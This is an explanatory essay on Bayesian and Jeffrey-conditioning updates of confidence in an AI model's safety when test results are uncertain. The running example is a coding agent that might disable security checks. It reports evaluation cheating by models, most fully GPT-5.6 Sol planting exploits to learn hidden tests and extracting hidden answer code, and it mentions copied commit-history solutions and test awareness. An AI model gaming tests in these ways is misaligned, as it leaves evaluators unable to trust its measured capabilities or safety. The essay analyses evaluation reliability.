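# Updating belief in an AI model's safety from uncertain test results

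## Safety, test outcomes and reported results

A safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI model would, or could, do harm once people use it. Developers test their own models, and outside organisations and government institutes test them too. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, restrict it or hold it back.

A good result on a safety test is evidence, but not proof, that a model is safe. How much it should raise an evaluator's confidence depends on how well the test separates safe models from unsafe ones and on how likely the model was to be safe before the test. The standard rule for calculating this, Bayes' theorem, applies when the evaluator knows the test result. Evaluators of AI models often don't, because graders make mistakes, some tasks are impossible to pass and others are too easy, and people can disagree in good faith about whether a particular run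 counts. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for uncertain evidence, now known as Jeffrey conditioning.

### Three statements about one test

Suppose a company wants to use a model as a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands without a person approving each step. The company worries that the model will switch off security checks that keep it from finishing a job. Its engineers write 200 test jobs in which switching off a check is the quickest way to finish, and they define a pass as leaving every check on in all 200. A program then reads the logs and prints "pass" or "fail".

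A reported pass does not settle whether the model truly passed the test or whether it is safe. Let S be the statement that the model is safe, and U the statement that it is not. Let T be the statement that the model truly passed the test as the engineers defined it, and F the statement that it truly failed. Let R be the statement that the grader reported a pass. The grader is the person, program or other model that decides whether a run counts as a pass.

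R is true and T is false if the model disabled a check in a way the log reader does not look for. Even if the log reader was right, T can be true and S false, because the real jobs may be more awkward than any of the 200 in the test and the model may behave worse on them. Errors can also make a model look less safe than it is. A log reader can mistake a harmless restart for a switched-off check, and a contrived job can lead a model to do something it would never do in ordinary use.

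The right repair depends on what went wrong. Reading the logs by hand brings the reported result R closer to the test outcome T, but if the test's jobs were too easy, the engineers need to replace them with harder ones.

### What "safe" has to specify

We can assign a probability only to a statement that is either true or false, and "the model is safe" is not yet such a statement. Engineers in older industries met this problem when they began writing safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe "for a given context of operation", and a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object.

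The definition of S therefore has to specify a property, a setting and a period. The property matters because a model that never tampers with a security check might still explain how to make a poison. The setting matters because a model's behaviour varies with its instructions and the software around it. The period matters because, as Lee and colleagues point out, many applications run on a model maintained by another company, which may change it without notice. A probability calculated for the March version does not apply to the April version.

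The answer to a safety question can depend on the period it covers. In an evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026), an organisation that tests the most capable AI models, asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research and development at Anthropic. It also asked whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that work while the model was in development. Both questions concern the same property and the same company, but their answers could differ. METR said it did not try to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties (roughly, whether its aims and conduct are what its developers intend), so anyone who took the result as a general certificate of safety would be relying on a claim METR did not examine.

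For the coding agent, let S be the statement that this version of the model, working in the company's repositories under its current instructions, will not switch off any security check during the next six months.

### When the outcome itself is in doubt

In the coding example, an engineer could establish T by reading enough logs. Real outcomes can be much harder to establish, as a few evaluations from 2026 show. These evaluations tested capability (what a model can do) rather than safety, but they are good illustrations because the evaluators published their scoring problems in detail.

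METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published a summary that June. It measured the model's 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A longer horizon indicates a more capable model. Sol cheated, by which METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

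METR normally scores a cheating run as a failure, but it also published results for the other scoring options. The last column shows how this choice could affect a hypothetical developer who has promised to release a model only if its time horizon is below 60 hours. The limit is invented and appears only in that column.

| Cheating runs count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Below 60 hours? |
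|---|---|---|---|
| failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | yes |
| nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | no, but the interval spans the limit |
| successes | over 270 hours | not given | no |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours is roughly level with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven full-time working weeks. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, so a handful of runs can change the estimate a lot.

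METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems reasonable, but METR's confidence came largely from evidence outside the test.

Part of the problem is that each row of the table defines "success" differently, and reading the logs won't show which definition is correct. An evaluator can address this by choosing a definition before the test starts. Detecting cheating is harder. Under the standard rule, a cheating run that nobody notices counts as a success, so the 11.3-hour figure depends on how well the evaluators spotted cheating.

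Sol is not unusual. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built a benchmark called CheatBench to measure how often models take forbidden shortcuts, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating probabilities from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok.

With Sol, the doubt came from the model's own conduct, but a test can also be faulty before any model takes it. SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks built from real problems in software projects. A model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and the change counts as a solution only if it passes a set of hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 of the original problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, but many faulty problems remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138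 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the review found material faults in 59.4% of them.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests required details the description never mentioned. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, so a model that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality beyond what was described. One description, for instance, covers a single bug, while its tests cover that bug and two others.

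The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited problems, the 27.6% of the benchmark that a strong model often failed, where one would expect broken tasks to be concentrated. The 82 broken problems are about 16% of the full 500, and that is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362. More importantly for safety work, an audit that starts from failures will mostly find graders that fail good work. It has little chance of finding graders that pass bad work, which is the error a safety assessor has most reason to fear.

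A later audit, reported in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, gives some evidence about false passes. OpenAI had recommended that developers move to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, marked 200 of the 286 as broken, and human engineers, five to a task, marked 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole set was broken. One fault was low-coverage tests, which check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. The two reviews were fairly close on how many tasks were broken, but differed by more than a factor of two on the fault that produces false passes.

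Another audit, in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. This is lower than OpenAI's figure, but "unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken", which also covers solvable tasks with lax tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after discovering that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which are public records of past changes. If the rules require a model to do its own work, those runs are true fails that were reported as passes.

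Contamination is a different problem, in which a model has seen the test material during training. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had thought almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on release notes for a parameter that the hidden tests required. The code worked, so passing it was correct. However, a correct pass is weaker evidence of engineering skill when the model has already seen the test material, and a better grader would not change that.

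These percentages are not grader error rates, because a broken task may still give the correct verdict on a particular model. Measuring how often a grader errs requires a separate study.

### Degrees of belief and Bayes' theorem

To calculate how much a pass should change its belief that the model is safe, the company first needs a number for what it believed before the test. Probability here means degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). P(S) = 0.5 means that the company thinks the model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and would take an even bet on either side. The 0.5 describes what the company knows, since the model either will or will not switch off a check in the next six months. Someone with better information could reasonably give a different figure.

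A conditional probability is a degree of belief under a supposition. P(S|T), read as "the probability of S given T", is the probability that the model is safe, supposing that it truly passed. It equals the probability that both are true divided by the probability of a pass, P(S and T)/P(T). P(T|S) is instead the probability that a safe model passes, and it can be high while P(S|T) is low.

Bayes' theorem gets from one to the other:

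$$P(S\mid T)=\frac{P(T\mid S)\,P(S)}{P(T\mid S)\,P(S)+P(T\mid U)\,P(U)}$$

The theorem divides the probability that the model is safe and passes by the probability that it passes, whether safe or unsafe. The result is the share of the probability of passing that comes from safe models.

The company's numbers are invented and deliberately round. Before the test, the probability that the model is safe, P(S), is 0.5. An unsafe model truly fails with probability P(F|U) = 0.9 (the detection rate), and a safe model truly fails with probability P(F|S) = 0.1 (the false-alarm rate). The grader correctly reports 95% of true passes and 95% of true fails, whether the model is safe or unsafe.

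Leave the grader aside for a moment and suppose that the engineers have read every log themselves, so that they are certain of T. A safe model passes with probability 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Then

$$P(S\mid T)=\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.5}=\frac{0.45}{0.50}=0.9$$

The same sum is easier to see with 1,000 imaginary models, half of them safe:

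| | True pass (T) | True fail (F) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (S) | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Unsafe (U) | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Of the 500 models that pass, 450 are safe. A certain pass therefore takes the company from 0.5 to 0.9.

Using odds makes this calculation shorter. A safe model is nine times as likely to pass as an unsafe one (0.9 against 0.1), so the likelihood ratio of a pass is nine. The odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here the odds that the model is safe go from 1:1 to 9:1, which is again a probability of 0.9.

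### Two ways to argue from a pass

People rarely write out Bayes' theorem when they argue that a model is safe. They usually make one of two arguments in words. The first is "it passed, and models that pass are safe", which is modus ponens: if T then S; T; therefore S. The second is "an unsafe model would have failed, and it did not fail", which is modus tollens: if U then F; not F; therefore not U, so S.

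Both forms are valid, meaning that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. "If the model passed, it is safe" and "if the model is unsafe, it failed" both rule out only an unsafe model that passes. In ordinary logic the two forms are therefore almost the same argument, and choosing between them is a matter of style.

No real test supports premises that strong, so each needs a "probably": models that pass are *probably* safe, and an unsafe model would *probably* have failed. The two premises are then no longer equivalent. The first is about P(S|T), which depends partly on how likely safety was before the test. The second is about P(F|U), the detection rate, which concerns only unsafe models. Both happen to be 0.9 in the company's example because it starts from even odds and has matching error rates.

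Suppose instead that P(S) = 0.05 and the test is unchanged. Of 1,000 such models, 50 are safe, and 45 of those pass. The other 950 are unsafe, and 95 of those pass. The detection rate is still 0.9, but 45 of the 140 models that pass are safe, so P(S|T) drops to about 0.32. An evaluator could truthfully say that the test detects nine in ten unsafe models and did not flag this one, yet the model would still be more likely unsafe than safe.

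The remaining premise, "it passed" or "it did not fail", also needs a "probably". Unless the engineers read all the logs, the company is not certain that the model passed (T). It has only a reported pass (R) from a grader that errs one time in twenty, and the increase from 0.5 to 0.9 assumed that T was certain.

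## Jeffrey conditioning on a test that was probably passed

Suppose the company has allowed for the grader's errors and concluded that the model truly passed with probability 0.95. The probability that the model is safe would be 0.9 if the company were certain of a true pass, and 0.1 if it were certain of a true fail, because 50 of the 500 failing models in the earlier table were safe. The company is certain of neither, so it averages the two values, weighting each by its current probability for that outcome.

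Jeffrey's rule is this weighted average. Let x be P(S|T), the probability of safety given a true pass, and let z be P(S|F), the probability of safety given a true fail. Let y be the probability, after the evaluation, that the model truly passed. Then

$$P_{\text{new}}(S)=xy+z(1-y)$$

and in the example

$$P_{\text{new}}(S)=0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.05=0.855+0.005=0.86$$

A probable pass therefore raises the company's confidence in the model from 0.5 to 0.86, whereas a certain pass would have raised it to 0.9. When y = 1, the rule gives x, the ordinary Bayesian answer. If the evaluation leaves the probability of a true pass at its old value of 0.5, the company's confidence also stays at 0.5.

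Uncertainty about the result raises the probability that the model is unsafe from 0.10 to 0.14, and 0.045 of the 0.14 comes from the 5% chance that the model truly failed. A more discriminating test widens the gap. If x were 0.999 and the other numbers stayed the same, a certain pass would leave a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe, and a probable pass would leave 4.6%. Treating the reported pass as certain would then understate the risk by a factor of about 46.

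*Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) gives a medical example of this mistake, using invented numbers. An AI tool assesses a patient with chest pain and gives acid reflux a probability of 52%. Patients who actually have reflux have a 0.1% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days. But the tool also gives three dangerous conditions a combined probability of 30%. Applying Jeffrey's rule across all five possible diagnoses gives this patient a risk of 5.57%. Aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery) accounts for more than a third of that risk, although its probability is only 4%.

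### Deriving the rule

The derivation needs one theorem and one assumption. The theorem is the law of total probability. A safe model either truly passed or truly failed, so the probability of safety is the sum of the two cases. This holds for the company's beliefs after the evaluation just as it did before:

$$P_{\text{new}}(S)=P_{\text{new}}(S\mid T)\,P_{\text{new}}(T)+P_{\text{new}}(S\mid F)\,P_{\text{new}}(F)$$

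Here P_new(T) is y and P_new(F) is 1 − y. The two conditional probabilities are a problem, because the company worked out x and z before the evaluation and the equation calls for their values afterwards. The assumption that closes the gap is rigidity, which says that the evaluation changed neither of them:

$$P_{\text{new}}(S\mid T)=x \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{new}}(S\mid F)=z$$

Substituting these gives Jeffrey's rule. The evaluation may change how likely the company thinks a true pass is, but it must not change how likely the company thinks the model is to be safe given a true pass or a true fail.

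Rigidity can fail in ordinary ways. Suppose an engineer reads a log and finds that the model tried to switch off a check, hit a permissions error and gave up. Every check stayed on, so the run still counts as a true pass. But the company should now be less confident that a passing model is safe, so x should now be below 0.9. Rigidity can also fail when a model recognises that it is being tested.

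Jeffrey states in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that, when the old and new beliefs each obey the axioms of probability, the rule holds for every statement the company might ask about if and only if rigidity holds for every one of them. For a single statement such as S, the rule could also give the right answer by luck, if an error in x cancelled an error in z.

He makes the same point about ordinary conditioning. Becoming certain of T justifies moving to P(S|T) only if P(S|T) has stayed the same. Ordinary conditioning therefore also relies on rigidity, but only for x, since z drops out when y = 1.

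Some writers have defended the rule as the most conservative update because, of all the belief states that give T the new probability, it picks the one closest to the old beliefs on several standard measures of closeness. Jeffrey thought these results mainly support the measures rather than the rule, because the rule is correct where rigidity holds and has no justification where rigidity fails.

### Evidence that nobody can put into words

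Jeffrey set out the rule in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) to fill a gap in the usual Bayesian account, which assumes that people can state the new evidence they condition on. In his best-known example, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. It looks green, but it might be blue, and there is a slight chance that it is violet. Seeing the cloth changes the person's beliefs about its colour without making any colour certain.

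Jeffrey argues that people often cannot come up with any statement that captures what they learned and that they would be willing to treat as certain. This is his answer to the objection that the person is at least certain of how the cloth looked. His example comes from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. You are about to hear a recording of someone reading Shakespeare. You know the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and you think the two about equally likely. After a few words you are 90% sure that it is Gielgud. Something definite in the voice caused the change, but you couldn't describe it, and you wouldn't recognise a correct description if you saw one.

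Rigidity holds for the statement that the reader, whoever he is, loved the actress Vivien Leigh. You thought this likely if the reader was Olivier and unlikely if he was Gielgud, and hearing the voice changes neither opinion. Your new probability for the statement is therefore 0.9 times your old probability for it if the reader is Gielgud, plus 0.1 times your old probability for it if he is Olivier. The result is low because the low probability for Gielgud gets most of the weight.

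An evaluator can be in much the same position. An engineer who has spent two days reading the agent's logs may be 95% sure that no check went off, based on hundreds of small details. She could not list those details, so she can give the company a value for y but no sentence to condition on.

### Conditioning on the report

The company's log reader is a simpler case because its evidence can be stated in one sentence, "the grader reported a pass" (R). The company can read R on the screen, so it can apply Bayes' theorem to R directly instead of using Jeffrey's rule.

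For this it needs the probability of a reported pass from a safe model and from an unsafe one. A safe model can get one in two ways. It truly passes (0.9) and the grader is right (0.95), or it truly fails (0.1) and the grader is wrong (0.05). The same reasoning applies to an unsafe model, with the pass rates reversed:

$$P(R\mid S)=0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.05=0.86$$

$$P(R\mid U)=0.1\times0.95+0.9\times0.05=0.14$$

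$$P(S\mid R)=\frac{0.86\times0.5}{0.86\times0.5+0.14\times0.5}=0.86$$

The answer is again 0.86. P(R|S) happens to have the same value because the starting odds are even and the error rates match. The likelihood ratio of a reported pass is 0.86/0.14, or about 6.1, compared with 9 for a pass the company is certain occurred.

We can see why the two methods had to agree here by counting. Suppose 2,000 models, half of them safe, all go through the test and the grader.

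| | Models | Reported as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, truly passed | 900 | 855 |
| Safe, truly failed | 100 | 5 |
| Unsafe, truly passed | 100 | 95 |
| Unsafe, truly failed | 900 | 45 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 models with a reported pass, 860 are safe. The 1,000 consist of 950 models that really passed and 50 that really failed, so y is 0.95. Of the 950 that passed, 855 are safe, so x is 0.9. Of the 50 that failed, 5 are safe, so z is 0.1. Knowing the report doesn't change x or z.

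For the general proof, start with total probability among the reported passes:

$$P(S\mid R)=P(S\mid T,R)\,P(T\mid R)+P(S\mid F,R)\,P(F\mid R)$$

The grader correctly reports 95% of true passes whether the model is safe or unsafe. Bayes' theorem, applied only to the true passes, then gives

$$P(S\mid T,R)=\frac{P(R\mid T,S)\,P(S\mid T)}{P(R\mid T)}=\frac{0.95\times x}{0.95}=x$$

The same step for the true fails gives P(S|F,R) = z. Since P(T|R) is y, the total probability P(S|R) is xy + z(1 − y), which is Jeffrey's rule.

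The proof assumes that, for a given true outcome, the grader is equally likely to report a pass whether the model is safe or unsafe. Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, give the same condition for any use of the rule: the evidence that produced the new y must not also change the probability of S given T. If unsafe models were better than safe ones at hiding a switched-off check from the log reader, the probability of safety after a reported pass would be lower than the rule gives, and the company would have to calculate P(R|S) and P(R|U) from separate error rates.

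### Mistaking the grader's accuracy for y

The grader is 95% accurate and y is 0.95, so it is tempting to conclude that they are the same number. This is probably the easiest mistake to make with Jeffrey's rule. Accuracy, as the company uses the word, is the probability that the grader reports a pass if the model truly passed (and likewise for fails). What the rule needs is the probability that the model truly passed if the grader reported a pass. To get from one to the other, the company has to bring in how likely a true pass was beforehand:

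$$y=\frac{0.95\,P(T)}{0.95\,P(T)+0.05\,(1-P(T))}$$

| P(T) before the report | y after a reported pass |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.994 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.826 |

All three rows use the same grader. In the last row, 200 of every 1,000 models truly pass, and the grader passes 190 of them. The other 800 truly fail, but the grader passes 40 of them. So 190 of the 230 reported passes, or 82.6%, are genuine.

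Using the grader's accuracy as y can change a decision. Suppose the company had started with P(S) = 0.125 and used the same test. The probability of a true pass is then 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.1 = 0.2, as in the last row. Because x and z depend on the starting belief, they change too, to 0.5625 and about 0.016. With the correct y of 0.826, the probability that the model is safe is 0.47. With the grader's accuracy as y, it is 0.54, which wrongly makes the model appear more likely to be safe than unsafe.

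A high y doesn't guarantee good news either. A very easy test might pass every safe model and four in five unsafe ones. If the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, the probability of a true pass is 0.9, and a reported pass raises it to y = 0.994. But even a true pass is weak evidence of safety on this test. Since x is only 0.556 and z is zero, the company's confidence that the model is safe rises from 0.5 to just 0.55.

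*Learning with Confidence* (Richardson, 2025) distinguishes how much to trust a source from how likely its statement is to be true. If a source you don't trust tells you something you already believe, you still believe it, but not because of the source. Suppose the model has a 0.9 probability of having passed the test, and the company replaces its log reader with a fair coin. If the coin lands on "pass", y, the probability that the model passed, is still 0.9. Someone who entered the coin's accuracy as y would set it to 0.5 and lose confidence in the model for no reason.

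A grader can also have high accuracy even if its reports contain no information about which models passed. If nine in ten models truly pass, a program that always prints "pass" is right 90% of the time.

### Entering a likelihood ratio instead

Because y mixes the grader's evidence with the company's earlier beliefs, separating them can be cleaner. In 1988, the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a method for this called virtual evidence. The evaluator estimates how many times more probable the evidence is if the model truly passed than if it truly failed, then calculates y from that ratio and the earlier beliefs.

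For the log reader this ratio, λ, is 0.95/0.05 = 19. In the form that Munk and colleagues give, the update multiplies every case that contains a true pass by λ and then rescales:

$$P_{\text{new}}(S)=\frac{\lambda\,P(S,T)+P(S,F)}{\lambda\,P(T)+P(F)}=\frac{19\times0.45+0.05}{19\times0.5+0.5}=\frac{8.6}{10}=0.86$$

The update depends only on the ratio of the grader's "pass" rate on true passes to its "pass" rate on true fails. A more cautious grader might print "unclear" on most runs, and print "pass" for 19% of true passes and 1% of true fails. When it prints "pass", the update is the same, because 0.19/0.01 is also 19. The method still assumes that the evidence bears on safety only through the test's true outcome, so it does not correct for a grader that errs differently on safe and unsafe models.

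Converting between the two inputs is easy. The odds of a true pass after the report are λ times the odds before it:

$$\frac{y}{1-y}=\lambda\times\frac{P(T)}{P(F)}$$

Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, analysed and unified the two methods. Given the starting beliefs, either method can reproduce the other's answer. They differ in what the input number means, and the choice between them depends on what the person or program supplying that number has already taken into account.

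Humpherys and Jones point out that doctors routinely make this distinction. They combine a laboratory result with their own estimate of how likely the disease was, but they let a consultant's considered opinion replace that estimate. The log reader is like the laboratory test. Its error rates come from runs with known outcomes, and it doesn't take this model's history into account, so the company should enter a ratio. The engineer who spent two days on the logs, and who also knows how similar models behaved, is more like the consultant. If she says she is 95% sure, y is 0.95. Treating her 95% as a ratio of 19 would count part of the company's evidence twice and, if P(T) was 0.9, would raise her 0.95 to 0.994.

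An AI grader that prints "probability of a true pass: 0.95" fits neither case neatly. The number looks like a value for y, but it may already reflect the mix of runs in the grader's training data. Humpherys and Jones work through a similar problem in breast imaging, also with invented numbers. A tool gives a scan a probability of 0.70 of being in the "probably benign" category and 0.30 of being in a more suspicious one. Its developers built it where those categories occur in a ratio of 90 to 10. In a clinic where the ratio is 60 to 40, the same scan should get 0.28 and 0.72, which raises the risk of cancer from 2.5% to 4.6%.

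The correction divides the grader's odds by the odds of a true pass in its training data to recover the ratio, then multiplies the new model's prior odds by that ratio. If half the runs in the AI grader's training data were true passes, its 0.95 corresponds to a ratio of 19. For a model with a 0.2 prior chance of a true pass, y should then be 0.826, as in the table. A company that buys such a grader should therefore ask what share of the training runs were true passes.

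The harm from misreading the evidence varies a lot. Munk and colleagues solved three problems in which Jeffrey's rule was the correct method by design, then solved them again with the evidence misread. In a simple bell-curve model, the answers were indistinguishable when the prior belief was vague and the measurement precise, but very different when the prior was narrower and the measurement poor. In a simulation of a planet's orbit, misreading the timing errors significantly changed the estimated length of the orbit but not the other estimates. Similarly, in the pass/fail case, the two readings agree when P(T) is 0.5 and differ more as it moves away from 0.5. According to Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, there is also "no widely accepted perspective" on how to reason with soft evidence, his term for evidence that comes in degrees.

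Munk and colleagues also prove that a Jeffrey update fits the model the evaluator started with only if Bayes' theorem could have produced the new probabilities from that model. The company can therefore check a reviewer by averaging y over all the verdicts she might give, weighted by how likely each one is. The average must equal the P(T) the company started with. The log reader meets this condition because it produces 0.95 half the time and 0.05 the other half, which averages 0.5. If a reviewer never goes below 0.6, whatever the logs contain, the company can't accept her figures and also hold that a true pass was only 50% likely beforehand.

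### Does anyone need Jeffrey's rule?

In the coding example, the company got 0.86 by conditioning on the report, without using Jeffrey's rule. Some philosophers think an evaluator can always do this and that the rule is at most a convenience.

The best argument for this view is a theorem in *Bayes rules all* (Gyenis 2014), which builds on earlier work by Diaconis and Zabell. The theorem shows that ordinary conditioning can reproduce any Jeffrey update over a finite number of outcomes, provided the person first adds a suitable new proposition to those they have beliefs about. For a pass/fail test, this can be the proposition A, "whatever it was that I just learned". Its probability is set in proportion to y/P(T) given a true pass and (1 − y)/P(F) given a true fail, whether or not the model is safe. With y = 0.95 and P(T) = 0.5, these values are 1.9 and 0.1. Halving them gives probabilities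 of 0.95 and 0.05, the same as the log reader's rates, so conditioning on A gives 0.86.

Gyenis concludes that Jeffrey's rule deals with evidence that is certain but unspecified, although most people had described that evidence as specified but uncertain. He uses the same idea to explain why the order of two Jeffrey updates can change the result. When the same two numbers are entered in reverse order, they must stand for different evidence.

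Writing down the grader's error rates and the company's starting belief also makes the result easier to audit. Others can test the error rates against marked logs and argue about the starting belief, whereas they can't check a y of 0.95 reported on its own. They can also much more easily catch a reviewer who has counted the model's good reputation twice.

The opposing argument is that the construction set A's probabilities by working backwards from y, so it can't help anyone who is still trying to find y. Working forwards would require probabilities that nobody has. Before the recording started, the listener would have needed a probability for hearing exactly that sound from Gielgud and another for hearing it from Olivier. The engineer would have needed a probability for forming exactly her impression of the logs if the model had truly passed. METR's overall judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol rested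 on a similar mixture of evidence, and it would have been hard to write down in advance how likely that mixture was under each hypothesis.

The company could treat the engineer's verdict as the evidence and condition on "the engineer said 95%". That works if it has a record of her earlier verdicts on runs whose true outcome later became clear. It usually won't have such a record for a new kind of test.

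Jeffrey concluded more generally that rational belief need not rest on anything certain, a view he called radical probabilism. The philosopher C. I. Lewis had argued that nothing could be probable unless something was certain. On Jeffrey's view, even R is somewhat uncertain, since the printout might belong to last week's version of the model. A defender of ordinary conditioning can condition instead on "the screen seemed to show a pass", but a radical probabilist can question that too. This disagreement is too small to affect the probability a company would use to decide whether to release a coding agent.

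The theorem shows that a richer model always exists, but Jeffrey's examples show that an evaluator often can't build it in time to use it. In practice, the choice of method depends on whether anyone can state the probability of the evidence given a true pass, and given a true fail, without first deciding on y. If the evidence comes from an automated grader with measured error rates, they can, and conditioning on the report is better because other people can check it. Often nobody can do this for an expert's overall judgement, and invented likelihoods would only make her y look more rigorous than it is.

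Jeffrey's rule relies on rigidity, which is harder to defend in the cases that need the rule most. A program that prints one word can hardly reveal anything about safety beyond the test's outcome, so rigidity is fairly easy to defend there. An engineer who reads 200 logs learns far more than whether the model passed, and some of it, like the failed attempt to switch off a check, bears directly on whether the model is safe. After she has read them, the company should therefore ask her how likely the model is to be safe if it truly passed, and how likely if it did not. If her answers are no longer 0.9 and 0.1, the company should use her new figures for x and z.

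## Bounds on safety from a probable pass (modus ponens)

The company could calculate 0.86 only because it had a value for z, the probability that a model is safe given that it truly failed. In practice, z is often harder to estimate than x. A developer can track the models it releases and learn how many of those that passed turned out to be safe, but models that fail usually go back for more training, so developers rarely find out how they would have behaved in use.

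An evaluator who has x = 0.9 and y = 0.95 but no value for z still has the two premises of a modus ponens argument: a model that passes is probably safe, and this one probably passed. These premises give an interval for the probability that the model is safe, but not its exact value.

### From two premises to an interval

The law of total probability still gives P(S) = xy + z(1 − y). The unknown z lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and P(S) increases with z, so the extreme values of z give the extreme values of P(S). If no failing model is safe, z is 0 and P(S) is xy. If every failing model is safe, z is 1 and P(S) is xy + 1 − y. Therefore

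$$xy\;\le\;P(S)\;\le\;xy+1-y$$

and in the example

$$0.855\;\le\;P(S)\;\le\;0.905$$

Jeffrey's answer of 0.86 lies inside the interval, close to the bottom because z was only 0.1.

Of the 1,000 models with a reported pass in the earlier count, 855 truly passed and are safe, and 50 truly failed. Without z, the company doesn't know how many of those 50 are safe, so the number of safe models among the 1,000 could be anywhere from 855 to 905.

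No argument from x and y alone can narrow this interval, because every value in it belongs to some consistent set of beliefs. The two premises fix the probability that a model passes and is safe (xy) and the probability that it passes and is unsafe (y − xy). For failing models they fix only the total, 1 − y, so the probability that a model fails and is safe can be anything from 0 to 1 − y. *Probabilistic Deduction* (Fan, 2022) works through the general case. *A Generalized Probabilistic Version of Modus Ponens* (Sanfilippo, Pfeifer and Gilio, 2017) proves for a broader form of the argument that any three values between 0 and 1 are coherent as x, y and z, meaning that nobody could use them to set up bets that someone who holds them is certain to lose.

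(Anyone checking the formula in that paper should note that its x is the probability of the premise and its y is the conditional probability. With those letters the upper bound should be xy + 1 − x, but the paper has xy + 1 − y.)

The proof assumes that passing and safety are logically independent. The company's definition of "safe" concerns six months of real work, so a model can fail the test and still be safe. If the company had instead defined every model that truly fails the test as unsafe, z would be 0 by definition and P(S) would be exactly xy.

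The width of the interval is 1 − y, the probability that the model truly failed, and does not depend on x. A more discriminating test with x = 0.999 would raise the bounds to 0.949 and 0.999, but the interval would still be 0.05 wide. To narrow the interval without learning anything about z, the company has to become more certain that the model passed. The table shows the interval for x = 0.9.

| y | Lowest P(S) | Highest P(S) |
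|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.901 |
| 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.905 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.995 |

The product of the two premises' probabilities is only the lower bound on P(S), the probability that the model is safe. At y = 0.95, the product understates P(S) by at most 0.05, but if evaluators can't agree whether the runs count and y is 0.5, it could be too low by as much as 0.5.

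The last row of the table is the company's position if the log reader prints "fail". P(S) could then be almost anything, and the company needs z to conclude much. Arguing that models that pass are safe, this one failed, and so it is not safe is invalid, an error logicians call denying the antecedent. People seem to find this case harder. *Human reasoning with imprecise probabilities* reports three experiments in which participants' answers agreed much better with the correct values for modus ponens than for denying the antecedent.

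The bounds are also a quick way to check someone else's figures. Fan gives an example in which both premises have probability 0.9 and the conclusion has probability 0.8. These figures are inconsistent, because the probability that the model passes and is safe is already 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which would leave −0.01 for the probability that it fails and is safe. A conclusion with probability above 0.91 would also be inconsistent with these premises.

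### Updating when only x stays the same

In 2009 the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel proposed these bounds as a principle for updating beliefs. After the evaluation changes the probability of a true pass to y, the new probability of safety should lie between xy and xy + 1 − y. The principle requires only x to be rigid, whereas Jeffrey conditioning requires both x and z to be. As y approaches 1, both bounds approach x, and the principle becomes ordinary conditioning.

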